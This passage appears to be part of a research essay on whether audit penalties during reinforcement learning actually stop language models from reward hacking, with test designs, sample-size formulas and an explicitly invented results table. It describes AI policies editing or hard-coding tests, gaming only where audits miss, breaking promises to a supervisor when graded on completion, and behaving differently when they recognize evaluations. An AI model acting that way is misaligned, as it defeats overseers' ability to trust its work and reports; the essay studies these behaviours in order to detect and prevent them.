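A policy may apply a lesson to new tasks but not to new exploits. In the audits by Li and colleagues, the policy also stopped exploiting on problems outside the training set, but the exploit there was the same as in training. The "Okay" replies and the retrained reward model show that other exploits can grow while earlier ones decline.

The training prompt can also limit where a learned behavior appears. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on four behaviors, including reward hacking, under 15 system prompts each, then compared how often each behavior appeared under its training prompt and under the others. Some behaviors, such as those learned under "You are a helpful assistant", appeared under almost every prompt, while others appeared mostly under the prompt they were trained with.

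The difference was partly predictable before training. For each system prompt, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts and measured the distance from the average under the default prompt. The behavior stayed more closely tied to its training prompt when this distance was greater, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suggest that a default persona influences behavior under all prompts, so changing it has broad effects.

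If penalties follow the same pattern, a developer who audits only under an unusual agent prompt could get honest work under that prompt and little change under others. Auditing under the default prompt and several ordinary ones as well would be an easy precaution. But the evidence comes from supervised training that added behaviors, and removing a behavior might work differently.

Training can also make learned behavior spread further across prompts. When the researchers first trained a model to respond to a playful prompt as it would to the default prompt, and it later learned reward hacking under the playful prompt, the gap in reward hacking between that prompt and the others fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero. Matching the playful prompt to three other personas instead reduced the gap to between 7 and 12 points, so only part of the effect was specific to the default.

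The same mechanism can spread exploits. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding by MacDiarmid and others that reward hacking learned under one system prompt persisted even under prompts that prohibited it. Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to penalize changes in the model's behavior under a reference prompt. In reinforcement learning, this reduced reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and accuracy still improved. A developer who combined this method with audits would have to choose the reference prompt carefully, because the method could also stop the lesson of an audit penalty from spreading.

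A broad lesson is not enough, because it can be a lesson about graders rather than the intended one. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will be rewarded and acts on it. A model that could hard-code the tests but refrains because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking, and its good behavior depends on expecting to be caught.

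More varied training may favor this kind of reasoning, because working out what the grader wants helps in every environment, not just the one where knowing how to edit a test function is useful. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more variety favors strategies that work across environments. In the simplified model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. Adding many kinds of exploit to the contrast pairs could therefore strengthen both of the last two explanations in the earlier table.

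It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. In the experiment with o3, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The difference could come from the models, the amount of training or the variety of tasks.

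## Testing what the policy learned

Contrast pairs, credits and prompts can make a policy more likely to learn one lesson than another, but the developer still has to find out which one it learned. A drop in the number of exploits that audits catch isn't enough to tell, because almost every lesson would produce that drop. The developer has to vary the conditions around the exploit and measure where the policy stops using it.

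The comparison needs three versions of the policy: a copy saved before the first penalty, the policy after training with penalties, and a control trained from the same copy for equally long on the same prompts, but without penalties. The control matters because exploits often become more common during training. If they rise from 24% to 50% of outputs in the control, a policy that ends at 20% after training with penalties has learned a great deal, even though its exploit rate is only slightly lower than at the start.

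### Crossing the exploit with the surface feature

The main test independently varies whether the policy can exploit and whether the surface feature is present. For the date-parsing agent, the developer lets the agent edit the test function in half of the trials and protects the function in the other half. Within each half, the prompt asks for long comments in some trials and no comments in the rest. The same tasks appear in all four conditions.

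The developer has to set the feature in the prompt instead of letting the policy choose it. A penalized policy might write long comments only on easy tasks, where it has little need to exploit, and comparing outputs with and without them would then mostly measure task difficulty. For the same reason, the developer should group outputs by the condition the prompt assigned, even when the policy ignored the request. If the policy often ignores the request, that is also a sign of avoidance.

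These results are invented:

| Policy | Exploits, comments requested | Exploits, no comments | Honest passes with protected tests, comments requested | Honest passes with protected tests, no comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 24% | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| After training with the penalty | 2% | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| Control run | 24% | 24% | 41% | 41% |

Exploits fell by 22 points when the prompt asked for comments and by 4 when it asked for none. A policy that had learned to stop exploiting would show similar declines in both cases, so this pattern indicates shallow avoidance. A developer who tested only heavily commented code, like the code in the caught attempt, would have reported that the penalty removed 92% of exploits.

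In the trials with protected tests, honest passes fell from 40% to 30% when the prompt asked for comments, so the policy has become worse at commented work in general. If the rate had stayed at 40%, it would be more likely that the policy had learned to avoid the exploit only in commented code.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used matched prompts to expose such conditional behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of standard questions. When the researchers changed a remark in the prompt about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were harmful.

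Testing a comparison model can show whether the changed prompts are simply harder. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) rewrote logic questions in the style of data-extraction tasks from the training data of Tülu 3, an open model. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, from another developer, answered with about the same length and accuracy as on the original questions.

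### How many outputs the test needs

To distinguish two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at 5% significance with 80% power, each condition needs about

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

outputs. This is the usual normal approximation, which Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, includes in a software library for comparing model evaluations. For 24% and 20%, it gives 7.85 × 0.3424 / 0.0016 ≈ 1,680. The invented example raises several questions, and they need very different numbers of outputs:

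| Question | Rates or changes to distinguish | Outputs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Did exploits fall where the prompt asked for comments? | 24% and 2% | About 33, a rough figure at such small counts |
| Did the decline depend on comments? | 22 points and 4 points | About 130 |
| Did exploits fall where the prompt asked for no comments? | 24% and 20% | About 1,700 |
| Would a decline half as large show up there? | 24% and 22% | About 6,900 |

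It therefore takes fairly little testing to detect shallow avoidance, but much more to establish that the policy also learned a little of the broad lesson.

The formula assumes independent outputs, but several answers to one task tend to be similar. With $m$ answers per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of outputs is multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With eight answers per task and a correlation of 0.3, the requirement rises from 1,680 outputs to about 5,200. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which used 13 repetitions per task, this factor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. Adding new tasks is therefore usually more useful than collecting extra answers to old ones.

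Testing all versions of the policy on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference between two models' scores on each question, which removes the variation in difficulty that both models share. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the two policies' scores halves the variance, so 840 tasks would give the precision that would otherwise take 1,680.

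A developer who tests 20 harmless features at the 5% level will get one false alarm on average. The significance threshold should therefore be stricter when more features are tested. When Chandrahas corrected a published ranking of nine models for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant, even though the benchmark had 14,042 questions.

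### Tests for the other lessons

A policy that passes the crossed test may still have learned only to leave the test function alone, so the developer should also test it where other exploits are available. *Countdown-Code* included such a test. During training, the policy replaced the function that checks its answer, and on the programming benchmarks it hard-coded the expected results of visible tests. The penalty reduced both, so its effect was not limited to one exploit.

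The effect can also be partial. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a policy against flattering its users and found that the rate at which it gamed coding tests fell from 61.3% to 48.2%. Training against flattery, test gaming and a preference for long answers together brought the rate down to 21.4%.

Testing the policy on honest tasks shows what it lost as exploits declined. *Countdown-Code* tried a strict warning in the prompt instead of a penalty, and exploits became rare, but the rate of real solutions fell to zero. Besides the success rate, the developer should record refusals and the number of turns and edits, because an agent that has learned to do less may still pass the easy tasks.

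The choice of denominator also matters. *Countdown-Code* counts exploits as a share of the answers that pass the visible tests, so that a policy that fails everything doesn't look honest. But if 40 of 100 attempts pass before the penalty, 10 of them by an exploit, and 20 of 100 pass afterward, 5 of them by an exploit, the share among passes stays at 25% while the share among all attempts falls from 10% to 5%. Reporting both figures shows that the policy passes less often but is no more honest when it does. The second figure should include failed exploits, since the policy may still be trying to exploit the tests and only have become worse at it.

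The count of exploits should come from a check that was not used in training, because monitors lose accuracy as a policy trains against them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) counts an exploit only when the judge that provides the reward accepts an answer that a reference solution shows is wrong. The developer also needs a written rule for telling exploits from ordinary bugs.

To test whether the policy games tasks where audits would miss it, the developer can give it the same task in one setting that looks audited and another that doesn't. One prompt might mention that a reviewer will inspect every file, while another describes a throwaway script. The control run, trained without the penalty, shows how much this wording alone changes behavior.

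Finally, the developer can continue training with the cheap check alone and see how fast the exploit returns. It is likely to return to some extent whatever the policy learned, because it earns full reward again, so the developer should compare its speed with how fast exploits spread in the control run. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests 200 outputs every ten steps and records the start of exploitation when the exploit rate is at least 5 percentage points above its initial value in two consecutive tests. At an initial rate of 2%, the standard error of each measurement is about one point, so noise alone would rarely meet this criterion.

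Each lesson from the date-parsing example should leave a different pattern:

| Lesson | Same exploit, feature present | Same exploit, feature absent | Other exploits | Honest work | Independent check and unaudited-looking settings | Further training without audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop gaming | Falls | Falls | Fall | Holds or improves | Confirm the decline | Exploits return slowly |
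| Stop this particular exploit | Falls | Falls | Continue or grow | Holds | Confirm the decline for this exploit only | Other exploits grow first |
| Avoid date tasks or long comments | Falls | Hardly changes | Fall only with the feature | Suffers with the feature | Show the same dependence on the feature | Exploits keep growing without the feature |
| Do less | Falls | Falls | Fall | Suffers everywhere | Confirm the decline, with shorter attempts | Effort and exploits recover together |
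| Game where audits miss it | Falls by the audit's count | Falls by the audit's count | Fall by the audit's count | Holds | Reveal exploits that the audit misses | Open exploits return |
| Learn nothing lasting | Falls briefly | Falls briefly | Change little | Changes little | Confirm the brief decline | Exploits return quickly |

A real policy will often show a mixture. The sizes of the changes then matter more than finding the one row that fits.

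### Following the grader or the users

These tests may not distinguish a reward-seeking policy from one that has learned to stop gaming. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that separates the two by changing what the model believes about its grader. The o3 results mentioned earlier came from this method.

They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a feature $f$, such as a compact way of building lists in Python, and users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy's code shows the feature, $G$ the grader and $D$ the opposing authority, the measure is

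$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents have to describe both sets of preferences because a model that learns only the grader's may attribute them to users too.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), tests the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b. One had learned to please users, another the grader, and the third OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing copy leaning slightly toward the grader.

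The largest effect in o3 concerned honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needs that tool to finish. A late training checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Learning to exploit training tasks also increased the gap. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it edited the tests to pass them. On short Python tasks, this model's average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similarly trained Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the increase suggests a general tendency to please the grader.

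A developer could measure this gap in the policy before the penalty, after it, and in the control run. If the gap grew most in the penalized policy, the penalty would have taught the policy to satisfy its grader, even if exploits had disappeared. Nobody has reported such a comparison for rare penalties, and it would require at least six fine-tuned copies. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that worked, and their models didn't always apply the new beliefs in complex tasks.

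### Policies that recognize a test

All of these tests depend on the policy behaving in them as it would elsewhere. Evidence for *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it, makes this doubtful. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

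A model can also react to signs of an evaluation without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that writes a certain marker more often when a prompt resembles an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero on every dataset. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

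The greater risk in comparing a policy before and after a penalty is that training changes how well the policy recognizes tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models became better at detecting signs of an evaluation after fine-tuning that made them more eager to please. If a penalty has the same effect, the policy could use fewer exploits in tests because it recognizes them more often, while behaving the same way in ordinary work.

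Developers can reduce this risk by taking test tasks from real use and measuring how well all three versions of the policy distinguish tests from ordinary tasks. They can also alter the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that pushing the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along a direction that distinguishes evaluation from deployment changed its behavior on three tasks, whereas random directions had no such effect. If exploits reappear when the developer pushes a penalized policy toward "deployment", the earlier decline in exploits probably depended on the policy recognizing the test. The push also lowers accuracy somewhat, so random directions are a necessary control.

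### One training run is one observation

Testing thousands of outputs measures one trained policy precisely, but another run with the same penalty could turn out differently. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to answer a nonsense word with another nonsense word. Three runs with identical settings produced models that did so for 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the effect of one training objective changed sign between runs, and results varied more between runs with the same objective than between the two objectives.

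When penalties are rare, the number a policy receives also varies by chance between runs. If the audit is expected to catch four exploits in a run, it has a 24% chance of catching at most two and an 11% chance of catching seven or more. Repeated runs should therefore differ in which outputs the audit selects, as well as in the policy's random choices.

A simple way to test the difference between penalized and control runs is to count how many ways of dividing the runs into two groups would give a difference at least as large. With three runs of each kind, there are 20 divisions and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, so even a perfect separation isn't significant at the 5% level. The smallest possible p-value is 0.03 with four runs of each kind and 0.008 with five. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used such a test on four or five runs per condition, because error bars based on outputs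 can understate the variation between runs.

More runs also give a better estimate of the size of the effect. In the robot-control tasks of *CRAX* (2026), the 95% interval around the average score was about ±90% of that score with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. For long agent trajectories, five runs may cost too much. The developer can then report one run as a case study, without claiming that the penalty usually has this effect.

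### Exploits too rare to count

If the policy seldom exploits even before the penalty, there may be too few exploits to measure a change. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of multi-step tasks with tools, compares two related DeepSeek models, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports their exploit rates as 13.9% and 0.6%, respectively. By the formula above, confirming that a penalty had halved the rate would take about 300 outputs per condition for the model trained with reinforcement learning and 7,800 for the other.

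A policy that produces no exploits in 300 outputs may still have a true exploit rate of up to about 1%. It may also fail too early to reach an opportunity to exploit, as *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) points out about its own short training runs.

Starting the policy just before it has a chance to exploit the tests makes exploits easier to count. Suppose that 5% of attempts reach a point where the tests fail and the policy could replace the test function, and that it does so in 20% of those cases. The overall rate is then 1%, and confirming that it had halved would take about 4,700 full attempts per condition. Continuing from a saved state at that point would reduce this to about 200 continuations per condition. The continuations don't show whether the policy now reaches that point less often, so the developer should also record how many ordinary attempts reach it.

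### Tracing the change to particular penalties

The control run shows what all the penalties did together. The effect of a single penalty is harder to determine, but it can be found exactly if the learner is simple enough. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated car that stores a value for every combination of situation and action in a table. They recorded every update, then replayed the log twice with changes to the final stage of training. The first replay left out all collisions, road departures and lesser hazards, and the second kept those events but removed their penalties. The original car reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, while neither altered version reached it from any of them.

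They then looked for the experiences behind 47 decisions. In 25 cases, removing one bad experience or its penalty changed the decision, so one penalty can have a lasting and identifiable effect. But a table stores each situation separately, so the experiment can't show how a penalty spreads through the shared parameters of a language model.

A language model generates its own training data, so a penalty can change what the model later trains on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) warns that replaying the recorded outputs without the penalty therefore answers a different question from training again without it. Replaying isolates the penalty's direct effect on the updates, while retraining also includes the effect of everything the policy would have written differently afterward.

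Retraining can identify the cause of a behavior in such a model. In an earlier version of the nonsense-word experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without the outputs that had received a bonus for the word. The behavior became 15 to 35 points less frequent, whereas removing the same number of random outputs had no effect. Methods that need less compute, which compare the gradient of each training output with the gradient of the behavior, did not reliably find those outputs. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone did at least as well in two of three runs. Without normalization, a large penalty would rank first regardless of what it taught the policy.

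Even retraining without the suspected outputs can identify a cause only if that cause is concentrated in a few outputs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) filtered out the 60,000 training examples most closely associated with flattery, and the retrained model flattered just as much. The test is better suited to rare audits, because the developer knows which few outputs received a penalty.

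That makes a small version of the retraining experiment practical. The developer saves the policy and the optimizer just before a step with a caught exploit, then takes the step twice, once with the penalty and once with the reward from the quick check. Comparing the two resulting policies on exploits, honest solutions and refusals, with and without long comments, shows the immediate effect of that penalty. Repeating this for several catches would show whether the penalties change behavior in the same direction, but not how long the effect lasts.

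### Comparing the model before and after

The crossed test covers only features the developer thought of. *Model diffing*, the search for systematic differences between two models, can suggest others. A simple method is to have a language model read outputs from both and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that this worked about as well as a method based on the models' internal features, and usually described the differences at a more abstract level. The penalized policy and the control run are the best pair to compare because both have had the same ordinary training.

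Comparing a model's activations across checkpoints can track a change that is not yet visible in its outputs. These comparisons often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Because dictionaries trained separately for each checkpoint don't correspond to one another, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trains one dictionary on activations from all checkpoints. A developer could then see whether a feature for long comments or one for cheating changes first.

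A fixed detector for a concept may also work throughout training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared a model's activation directions for three concepts before and after reinforcement learning and found them almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99, even when the policy could exploit its reward. The directions may not stay this similar when training includes a monitor's penalty, since Wong and colleagues found that activations shifted in some of those runs.

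A changed feature is only a candidate explanation until an intervention shows that it affects behavior. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026) sets a demanding standard, which is to rebuild the difference between two models from understandable parts and measure how much of the trained model's performance this recovers. To apply this standard to the date-parsing agent, the developer would take the policy from before the penalty and suppress its feature for long comments. If this reproduced most of the decline in exploits, along with the loss of honest passes on commented code, shallow avoidance would explain most of what the penalty did.
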